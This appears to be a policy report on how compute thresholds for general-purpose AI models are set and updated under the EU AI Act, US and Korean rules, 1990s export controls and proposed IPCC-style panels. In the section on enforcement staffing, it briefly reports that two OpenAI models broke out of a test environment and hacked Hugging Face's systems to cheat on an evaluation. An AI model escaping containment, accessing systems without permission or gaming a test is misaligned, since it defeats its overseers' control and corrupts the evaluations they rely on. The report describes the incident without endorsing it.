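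Rebuttals are the Act's remedy for a threshold that covers too many models. Their weakness is that someone at the Commission has to read each submission and, to assess it properly, examine the model, which is the case-by-case work a threshold is meant to avoid. The word "exceptionally" also suggests that the lawmakers expected few rebuttals. If the state of the art moves so far that most models above the threshold are unremarkable, the Commission would have to exempt most of them individually.

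### Bringing a model in

Designation works in the other direction. The Commission may place a model in the category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities, judged by the criteria in Annex XIII. There are seven:

- the number of parameters
- the size or quality of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy
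- the kinds of input and output the model handles, with biological sequences as one example
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Annex presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

The criterion on autonomy and tools covers much of what an operation count misses. A developer might train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, then give it long reasoning at run time, a web browser and the ability to run code. If the model performs as well as the leading models, the Commission can designate it. But the Annex sets no minimum benchmark result and no weights for the seven criteria. The Commission may specify and update the criteria by delegated act, under a separate power in Article 52(4).

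A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a model's designation after six months, giving detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider can ask again six months later. Article 52 does not provide for such repeat requests when a model was classified under the compute test and the Commission rejected the provider's arguments against classification.

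The Commission also has to find the model first. A company must report a model above the threshold, but it will usually have no reason to report one below it. The Act therefore gives a group of outside experts the job of alerting the Commission to such models.

### The scientific panel

Article 68 of the Act establishes the scientific panel, and Implementing Regulation 2025/454 sets its detailed rules. The Commission began looking for 60 members in June 2025 (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025) and appointed them on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The rules for general-purpose models had applied since 2 August 2025, so for their first ten months there was no panel to warn about a model that the threshold had missed.

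According to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, at least 80 per cent of the panel's members must come from the EU and its partner states in the European Economic Area and the European Free Trade Association, with one to three from each of those countries. Members serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* lists all 60, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and publishes their declarations of interest. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland chairs the panel. Most members work in academia, and the rest work in public-sector bodies, independent research or civil society. The ozone treaty's technology panel, by contrast, recruited people from the industries it advised on.

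The panel's formal tool is the qualified alert. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send one to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a contact point at the provider. Members may use information they have gathered on their own initiative, so they don't have to wait for a company to disclose anything.

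The panel can send an alert only if a simple majority of its members vote for it, according to Springlex's copy of the implementing regulation (*Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*). With 60 members, that means at least 31 votes, however many members take part. A recital reproduced by Springlex (2025) justifies the requirement by the possible consequences of an alert for the provider. The majority rule also makes a warning harder to send when only a minority of specialists, such as those who work on biological risks, can see the danger.

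When the scientific panel issues an alert, the Commission informs the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Commission may then demand documents, question the provider, evaluate the model or designate it as posing systemic risk, but the law does not require it to do any of these. The panel resembles the ozone treaty's assessment panels in this respect, because their findings also have no effect until governments act.

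The panel had probably issued no alert by late November 2026. The Commission mentions none in its accounts of the panel's work, though Article 90 does not require anyone to publish one. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, models becoming harder to monitor, and AI that improves AI. It then helped write the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. On 23 November the members discussed the scope of their first work, on model evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

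The compute threshold is not on that list, although work on evaluations could eventually produce the benchmarks that Article 51 lacks. The panel is well placed to recommend a new threshold, because its tasks include advising on how to classify models and several of its members have studied compute measurement or thresholds. But each of its alerts concerns a single model, and Article 51(3) gives it no formal role in changing the threshold for all models.

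### Sixteen months of discussion

By the summer of 2025 the threshold already seemed outdated. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), published by the regulatory news service MLex, reported that the Commission was due to meet with member states at the AI Board on 18 September and brief them on its plans for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Bengio and other experts supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already had one in Article 52, so they presumably wanted a version that providers could use more easily.

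The Commission preferred to keep the threshold question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules, which produced the omnibus four months later. It had a legal reason, since it can revise the threshold alone. Opening Article 51 to amendment would have let the Parliament and member states' governments bargain over the whole classification system.

In February 2026 MLex obtained an internal note listing which secondary rules under the AI Act the Commission would work on that year. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had "de-prioritized" the criteria for designating a model with systemic risk. The headline of *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), which is based on the same note, lists a review of the compute threshold as a priority and also reports that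 the systemic-risk criteria were set aside.

The two accounts are probably compatible, because the Commission has separate powers over the threshold (Article 51(3)) and the Annex XIII criteria (Article 52(4)). It seems to have kept a review of the threshold on its list and set the criteria aside. LexisNexis adds that it was unclear whether setting an item aside ruled out adopting it in 2026.

If that reading is right, the Commission chose to work in an awkward order. A review may well raise the threshold. Every model between the old and new thresholds would then lose its automatic classification, and the Commission could reclassify the risky ones only by using criteria it had declined to develop.

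An update to the threshold was on a priority list, but in April 2026 Bertuzzi (2026) reported, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the Commission had still not committed to one, even though experts and EU governments had urged it and tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. No draft delegated act on the threshold appears to have followed. The AI Board met on 18 November 2026, and a summary in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) lists AI literacy, testing schemes, market surveillance and prohibited practices among the subjects that governments discussed, but does not mention the threshold. The Board expects to meet next in early March 2027.

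### Thirty-six people

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that uses these powers had 36 staff a few days before they began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

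The unit had urgent work from the start. In July two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the Commission's response to such events as the first test of the rules. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Both are among the largest developers in the world, so the Commission has learned little from these cases about where to set the compute threshold.

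The AI Office will have more work because the omnibus made it solely responsible for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. The omnibus also states that the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but this does not override the budget procedure, so it guarantees no particular sum.

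Staff numbers matter when choosing a threshold. If the 103 to 306 models that Kumar and Manning projected for the end of 2028 all reached the EU market and the unit did not grow, each employee would have about three to nine models to monitor. Most of those models would be well behind the frontier.

The unit also relies heavily on what companies tell it. In November 2026 three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders. In their letter, which Uuk summarises, they point out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including claims about compute. Without a company's records, it is hard to contradict a report of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, because outsiders' best estimates can be wrong by a factor of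 3. Raising the threshold would leave the same problem for models near the new threshold.

### Raise it, lower it or leave it

The wording of the Act supports raising the threshold. It defines high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models, and Article 51(3) requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art. A model equal to the original GPT-4 was at the frontier in 2023 but is now far behind it. The definition, taken literally, no longer covers such a model, though the presumption based on training compute still does.

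Raising the threshold to 2 × 10^25 would exclude nine of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, including Mistral Large. A threshold of 10^26 would also exclude GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. Based on Epoch's projections, the category would contain about as many models at the start of 2027 after this tenfold rise as it did in mid-2025, though the number would soon climb again.

France and Germany's stated aim of reducing the burden on local companies is a weaker reason to raise the threshold than the one in the Act, because a company's nationality doesn't affect what its model can do. For now, though, both reasons support a modest rise, since the European models it would exempt are also well behind the frontier.

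The main argument for lowering the threshold is that efficiency gains already allow capable models such as DeepSeek-V3 to be trained with less compute than the threshold. This matters most if the aim is to guard against a fixed level of harm, but the Act's definition gives that aim little support because it is tied to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Simply lowering the threshold would also cover many harmless models and the small companies that make them, and neither the governments nor the experts in the 2025 debate are reported to have asked for that.

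Supplementing the compute threshold makes more sense. The Commission could name benchmarks under Article 51(3), so that a model that performs as well as the leading ones would be classed as a systemic-risk model however little compute it took. That requires tests that developers cannot easily game, and people with access to the models to run them. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office has begun asking outside experts how to evaluate systemic-risk models, which suggests that the methods are not settled. Benchmarks also go out of date, often faster than compute thresholds, so the Commission would have to keep both up to date.

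The main argument for leaving the threshold unchanged is legal certainty. Companies plan training runs many months ahead, and they can check those plans against a fixed figure of 10^25. Bertuzzi presents the dispute as a conflict between rules that adapt and rules that companies can predict. But the objection applies much more to lowering the threshold than to raising it. Lowering it could impose new duties on a company that had deliberately stayed below it, while raising it would only remove duties, though some compliance work would turn out to have been unnecessary. Advance notice could help companies prepare for a lower threshold, and the months of scrutiny in Article 97 already provide some.

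A better reason to wait before raising the threshold is that setting it too high is harder to correct than setting it too low. A low threshold creates paperwork for companies and takes up the AI Office's time, but providers can object under Article 52. If the threshold is too high, some capable models go unexamined, and catching them depends on designation criteria that the Commission has put aside and a panel that is still deciding what to work on. Raising the threshold would be easier to defend if the Commission adopted benchmarks or usable criteria in the same act or earlier. Even now, a developer that stays below 10^25 FLOP has little reason to believe that the systemic-risk duties apply to it, however capable its model is.

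## What other ways of updating a threshold have been tried or drafted?

The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold by delegated act, but so far it has not. Other arrangements give the decision to a president, an agency, or a legislature that hears expert advice first, or update the threshold by a formula written into the rule. Most of these start from 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU figure. They also differ in what happens to the threshold if nobody acts.

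### A president or an agency decides

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order also required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. The two thresholds applied until the Secretary defined those conditions. Updates did not need a vote in Congress, and the order set no waiting period for them.

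A president can revoke an executive order as easily as change it. President Trump revoked this one in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it and before the Commerce Department had replaced the temporary figures.

South Korea gave the same kind of power a firmer legal basis. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 together with an enforcement decree, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The act creates safety duties for "high-performance AI" but leaves the threshold to the decree, which the government can amend without going back to parliament. The science ministry set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The ministry drew partly on American practice, so South Korea now uses the threshold from Biden's order, although the order itself is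 no longer in force.

Korea also applies other tests to a model, including whether it represents state-of-the-art technology, according to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. When the law took effect, the Korean government believed that no existing model qualified, as Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI* reports. Epoch AI's estimates put the compute of at least two models, Grok 3 and Grok 4, well above 10^26 by then, so either the ministry did not accept outside estimates or the other tests excluded those models. The state-of-the-art test can also be updated to some extent without changing the decree, because officials can decide that an older model no longer meets it.

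In the United States, Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 calls for a classified benchmarking process to decide whether a system is a "covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Unlike a count of operations, this process can cover a capable model trained with little compute, but developers have no published figure to check a planned model against.

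Ten days after Trump signed that order, the government told Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone who was not a US national. Anthropic disabled access to both models on 12 June. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the directive. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Officials can issue an order about named models in a day, and it contains no numerical threshold to go out of date. But if the order is unpublished, other developers can't tell from it what would lead the government to restrict their models too.

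### The legislature decides, after advice

California's SB 53 covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including their affiliates' revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Every year the state's Department of Technology must assess whether these definitions still fit the technology. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The department only offers guidance to the Legislature, which would redefine who falls under the law, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

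Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the review exists because lawmakers expected more and more models to cross the compute threshold, which could extend the law beyond the well-funded companies they had in mind. The revenue test already deals with much of that problem. A start-up that cheaply trains a model using more than 10^26 operations in 2028 would have only the lighter duties until its revenue grew. Neither the compute threshold nor the revenue test covers a capable model trained with less than 10^26 operations, so the department would do more good by looking at that gap than by checking whether the threshold is too low.

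California's yearly review is stricter than the ozone treaty's four-year limit, but the process that follows the advice is slower. Lawmakers introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025 and it became law on 29 September, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). If a recommendation made on 1 January 2027 followed the same calendar, and the Legislature agreed at the first attempt, it would become law in the autumn. With fivefold annual growth, the largest training run would by then be about three times larger.

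New York ended up with the same definition as California. Its RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". She signed amendments containing the new definition on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

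The cost test that New York dropped would have automatically raised the amount of compute needed to meet it as computing got cheaper. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million and the price of computing falls by 30 per cent a year. After three years the same run costs $34 million, and a developer has to use 2.9 × 10^26 operations to spend $100 million. The test would not have adjusted for better algorithms, and companies can dispute the cost of a training run much more easily than the number of operations it used.

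The amended act also gives rulemaking power to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* says the office may adopt rules to implement the act. Such power doesn't ordinarily include changing a statute's definitions, so the legislature would probably still have to approve a new threshold. The office could usefully specify how developers should count their operations, which matters for any model close to the threshold.

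The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to put them through a federal testing programme before release, or pay at least $1 million a day. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems covered, and that definition would not have to mention compute. It would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which requires a vote in both houses and normally the president's signature.

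In the EU, a new threshold takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, whereas under the Senate bill it would fail unless Congress acted. The bill requires the Secretary to send Congress a yearly plan for oversight, including ways to account for more efficient algorithms, but it sets no date for revisiting the 10^26 figure. Congress has not acted quickly on the bill either. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) still listed the bill's referral to committee, on the day it was introduced, as the latest action.

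Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar based their proposal on capability instead. Sanders' office announced it on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The full text was not yet out, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban such systems outright and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process in place.

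Cheaper training does not make that definition obsolete, because it describes the danger directly. But competent testers could disagree about whether a model could "easily" be modified to reach human level. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill uses a similar definition of superintelligence, but only to direct research and planning. Developers' duties under their bill depend on the 10^26 line. The regulator that Sanders and Casar propose could end the pause by finishing its rules, but only Congress could revise the definition of superintelligence unless their bill also gives the regulator that power.

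### What happened to the computer limits of the 1990s

The United States has used a similar threshold before, in its export controls on high-performance computers, which measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1994 the government raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 1,500. From January 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China, Russia and certain other countries, or above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers there.

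Congress then slowed part of the system. The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998 required exporters to notify the government ten days before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to those countries. The president could raise this threshold, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days.

| Date | Licence limit for civilian buyers in China and Russia (MTOPS) | Increase |
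|---|---|---|
| January 1996 (in force) | 7,000 | |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 (announced) | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 (announced) | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

The civilian limit stayed the same for three and a half years, although computers kept getting faster. It was then raised five times in two and a half years. Increases to the notice level came into force months after they were decided. In July 1999 President Clinton decided to raise it from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS, but the new level did not take effect until January 2000. In the meantime, Apple released a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, that was fast enough to be covered by the old level, and advertised it as a supercomputer that the government treated as a weapon. Within weeks of the new level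 taking effect, Clinton announced another increase, to 12,500 MTOPS. That took effect in August 2000, and in the same month he announced an increase to 28,000.

Late in 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days. The next two increases in the limit were also much bigger, so technology took longer to catch up. By then officials had a different problem, because a buyer could get the performance of a large computer by linking many small ones, each below the limit. The government replaced MTOPS with another measure in 2006.

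The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, or about 1.7-fold a year. If a 180-day wait caused this much trouble at that pace, it would do more harm to a threshold meant to track AI training runs, which grow about fivefold a year. Another problem was that nobody raised the civilian limit between 1996 and 1999, and no law required the government to reconsider it on a fixed date and then act.

All of these changes raised the threshold. The usual argument was that faster computers had become so widely available that requiring a licence no longer kept them from anyone.

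### A line tied to the best open model

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency that had run the MTOPS limits, later turned that argument into a formula. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced AI models, those trained with 10^26 operations or more. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The rule exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

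Its second exemption is an indexed threshold, one defined by a formula tied to something that moves. A closed model needed no licence if its training took fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model. In effect:

*line = the higher of 10^26 and C*

*C = operations needed, with the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the best open-weight model*

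The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that a hostile government or terrorist group has no incentive to steal a closed model when it can download a better one. At the time, the bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it set the initial threshold there. The threshold would have risen as open models improved, with capability measured by performance on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes a scale that could "float upwards".

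To provide certainty, the rule stated that the number of operations "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". *C* would therefore stay the same even if better methods later halved the compute needed to match the best open model.

A threshold set this way can miss a closed model that is more capable than the best open one. Suppose the best open model is as capable as one trained with 4 × 10^26 operations using published methods. A company then trains a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations, using private methods that are twice as efficient. The closed model is as capable as one trained with 6 × 10^26 operations using published methods, but it needs no licence because the company used fewer than 4 × 10^26. This case is realistic, since the bureau observed in the same document that proprietary advances let closed developers get more capability from the same computing power.

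The formula also required people to pick the benchmarks, identify the best open model and estimate what it would take to match that model. An exporter could rely on any published guidance from the bureau, or any published technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. Otherwise, it could ask the bureau to classify its model.

The rule also covered distillation. If more than 10 per cent of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer had to count the operations that produced the data. If that model's weights were unpublished, the operations used to train it counted too. A small model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, half of them on answers from a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 to train, would therefore have a total above 2.3 × 10^26 and need a licence, even though its own training fell below the 10^26 threshold.

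For the chips used to train models, the rule gave most countries a fixed allocation of computing power for 2025 to 2027 only. The bureau declined to set a figure for later years because the technology and the politics were changing too fast, and it promised an annual review with three other departments.

Exporters were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* reports that the Trump administration rescinded the rule that month, and that the bureau had estimated that fewer than five models in the world were above the threshold. The formula was therefore never used to settle a disputed case.

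*The Open Weight Paradox* calls the rule largely symbolic because it exempted every open-weight model and every closed model weaker than the best open-weight one. That objection is fair if the aim was to keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands. But the bureau had the narrower aim of not requiring licences for what anyone could download, and the exemption makes sense for that. Oddly, the exemption also meant that any developer, including a Chinese one, could have loosened American export controls by publishing a good enough open-weight model.

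### A line tied to the largest training run

A simpler formula bases the threshold on the largest training run to date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 forecast by Kumar and Manning, compares thresholds of this kind with fixed ones. They projected that the total computing power available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 40 per cent of it would go to training models for release, falling to 30 per cent from 2027. They divided that share among models of different sizes in the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about nine-tenths of the compute. They ran the projection 1,000 times with different assumptions.

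Their published totals for fixed lines are cumulative, while those for relative lines count only the models released that year. Subtracting each year's median from the next puts them on roughly the same footing:

| Year | New models above 10^25 FLOP | New models above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 15 |
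| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 16 |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 15 |

The relative threshold would appeal to an office with a fixed budget because it would cover a median of about 15 models a year, while the fixed thresholds would cover a growing number each year. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range for 2028 of 7 to 35 models. A narrower threshold, covering models within a factor of about three of the largest training run, would cover 6 to 8 models a year.

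The early evidence fits the forecast for fixed thresholds. Kumar and Manning expected 32 to 64 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2025, with a median of 45, and Epoch AI had counted 33 by the middle of that year, plus 22 possible ones. For the end of 2026 they expected 51 to 119 models above 10^25, 12 to 38 above 10^26, and up to 5 above 10^27, with a median of 2. The largest training run known to Epoch, Grok 4's, used half of 10^27 FLOP. A count of zero above 10^27 is within their range, but it suggests either that the largest runs have grown more slowly than they expected or that companies have stopped disclosing them. Epoch's list stops too early to test the other 2026 figures. Kumar and Manning also checked their ranges against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, and all the counts fell inside, but this was a weaker test because they had fitted the model to data that included those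 years.

To see how a relative line behaves, set it at one tenth of the largest run. With Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the line today is 5 × 10^25. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B are below it and Grok 3 is above. Now suppose that a model trained with exactly 5 × 10^25 FLOP turns out to give useful help with a biological weapon. With the largest run again growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold:

| | Today | After one year | After two years |
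|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run (FLOP) | 5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.25 × 10^28 |
| Line at one tenth (FLOP) | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^27 |
| Compute needed for the dangerous ability (FLOP) | 5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.6 × 10^24 |
| Line divided by compute needed | 1 | 15 | 225 |

After two years, a developer could build the dangerous model with less than half a per cent of the compute that would bring it under the rule. A fixed threshold of 5 × 10^25 would also be too high by then, but only by a factor of 9. Indexing makes the gap 25 times wider because it raises the threshold as fast as the frontier grows. The model that first showed the ability would have dropped out of the rule almost immediately. Even Grok 4, the largest model at the start, would drop out after about 17 months, unless the law kept covering models once they had come under it.

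One company can also move the threshold for everyone. If a developer trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would jump to 5 × 10^26, and every rival below that would be freed from its duties without having changed anything. The highest public estimate of training compute has not risen since Grok 4's release in July 2025, so a threshold based on public estimates would have stayed the same for well over a year while the leading models improved. A regulator would need developers' own figures, including those for unreleased models.

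Companies would find a moving threshold harder to plan around than a fixed one. To address this, Kumar and Manning suggest that the regulator set the threshold at the start of each three-month period, based on the largest model that exists on that day. But many training runs take longer than three months, so a model could be above the threshold when training starts and below it when training ends. Applying the threshold in force on the first day of training would avoid this.

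The paper does not choose between fixed and relative thresholds. A regulator could use both, with a relative threshold for the frontier and a lower, fixed one for a particular danger. Biden's order came closest to that kind of fixed threshold with its separate figure of 10^23 for biological models, and someone would have had to keep lowering that number as methods improved.

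## What would an IPCC for AI do, and who has proposed one?

Anyone who revises a threshold has to know how far the technology has advanced. Governments with compute thresholds mostly leave that assessment to their own officials and advisers. Since 2018, politicians, company executives and researchers have proposed an international body to do it. They usually model it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. But several of the proposals would leave out the IPCC's most distinctive feature, governments' control over the wording of its summaries.

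### How the IPCC writes a report

The UN's weather and environment agencies set up the IPCC in 1988. It has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. The procedure, as the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* describes it, has five main steps:

1. Experts draft an outline. The governments decide whether to go ahead, and agree on the scope, schedule and budget.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the IPCC's elected scientific leadership chooses among them.
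3. The authors assess the published research and write a draft, which outside experts review.
4. Experts and governments comment on a second draft and on a short Summary for Policymakers.
5. The governments approve the summary and accept the full report.

An IPCC assessment cycle takes five to eight years, according to Hughes's *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, a paper for the designers of a similar body on drug-resistant infections.

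Governments "approve" the summary by discussing it line by line with the authors until they agree, according to an IPCC factsheet (2024). They "accept" the full report, which means only that they find it comprehensive, objective and balanced.

De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes the approval sessions, partly from her own observation. A session usually lasts a week. The chair presents one sentence or figure at a time, and delegates ask for changes. If a few remain unhappy, they talk it over with the authors in a corner of the room. If many do, the chair sends the sentence to a separate group led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. When no wording satisfies everyone, the IPCC can record the disagreement, or the governments can agree to delete the sentence.

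Governments can hardly change a finding against the report authors' wishes without exposing the IPCC to severe criticism. When delegates came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from a 2014 report, the authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached agreement the next day. But governments often get their way. According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, Finland wanted a recent summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line did not appear.

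Hughes reports that roughly 120 of the IPCC's 195 member governments attend its plenary meetings, and only about 40 are active in approving documents.

### How the ozone panels differ

The Montreal Protocol's assessment panels work to narrower instructions. Their first terms of reference, in UNEP's *Annex VI*, set out the chapters of the scientific report and their length, and required a ten-page summary that policymakers could understand. The experts had to work to a timetable "dictated by the needs of the Parties". Recent requests from the parties, in UNEP's list of decisions, concern HFC-23 emissions and inhalers with propellants that do less harm to the climate.

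The parties also appoint the members of the technology panel, for up to four years at a time. Members may not currently represent a government or take instructions from one. According to UNEP's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, the experts reach consensus among themselves on their reports and must reflect minority views. The panel does not recommend policy, and the rules do not give governments line-by-line approval of the text.

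Under the ozone treaty, the parties that asked the question can then adjust the limit themselves. IPCC reports inform a separate set of climate treaties, and Hughes notes that they had no formal role in checking progress under those treaties until the Paris Agreement of 2015. They now feed into a review every five years, which is meant to inform the targets that countries set for themselves. Governments therefore argue over the wording of the summary in the IPCC, but over the limits under the ozone treaty.

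An IPCC-style report on AI might devote a chapter to what researchers know about the link between compute and danger. An ozone-style panel might instead have a year to answer a specific question, such as how much compute it now takes to match the original GPT-4. The panel's report would be much less informative about AI in general, but a regulator could use it to revise a compute threshold.

### The proposals so far

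France and Canada proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, and the plan became the Global Partnership on AI, which researched a range of AI issues for 28 countries and the EU. According to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, had absorbed the partnership by 2024. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 revived interest in a body devoted to assessing advanced AI.

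*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose eleven authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, suggested a Commission on Frontier AI. The paper named three possible models for it: the IPCC, a similar body for biodiversity, and the ozone treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel. The last is the clearest link between these proposals and the ozone treaty, but the paper borrows only the idea of experts who establish a common view of the science. It leaves rules to a separate organisation and does not propose that governments adjust limits after each assessment.

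Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, made the best-known appeal in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), published that October, shortly before the first international summit on AI safety. They wanted a body that would tell governments which models exist, what they can do and where they might be in three years. A week later, they and five others, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out its principles in a *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (2023).

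Researchers would run this panel without diplomats or political appointees, so it would summarise the science as the IPCC does, but without governments approving the text. It would have no regulatory power and would protect companies' intellectual property. These terms suited Suleyman and Amodei, who both led AI companies at the time and were describing a body that would assess their own products. Companies might also refuse to share anything without such terms.

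Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single body could do everything people wanted from an "IPCC for AI". Their paper, which the Carnegie Endowment published after an expert workshop, recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one with close government involvement, as in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write the other, on the risks of advanced AI, continuing the work of the International AI Safety Report, which the UK government had commissioned. Pouget and colleagues considered three hosts for the independent report and found faults with all of them. The OECD, for example, had long experience of producing yearly expert reports, but China was unlikely to join as an equal partner.

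The UN then began drafting a resolution to create its own panel. In response, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from Oxford, proposed a single body with two levels. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the main report, and a council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly, would approve it. One of the body's working groups could propose thresholds for evaluating capabilities and risks, so this plan addresses the problem of outdated limits more directly than most.

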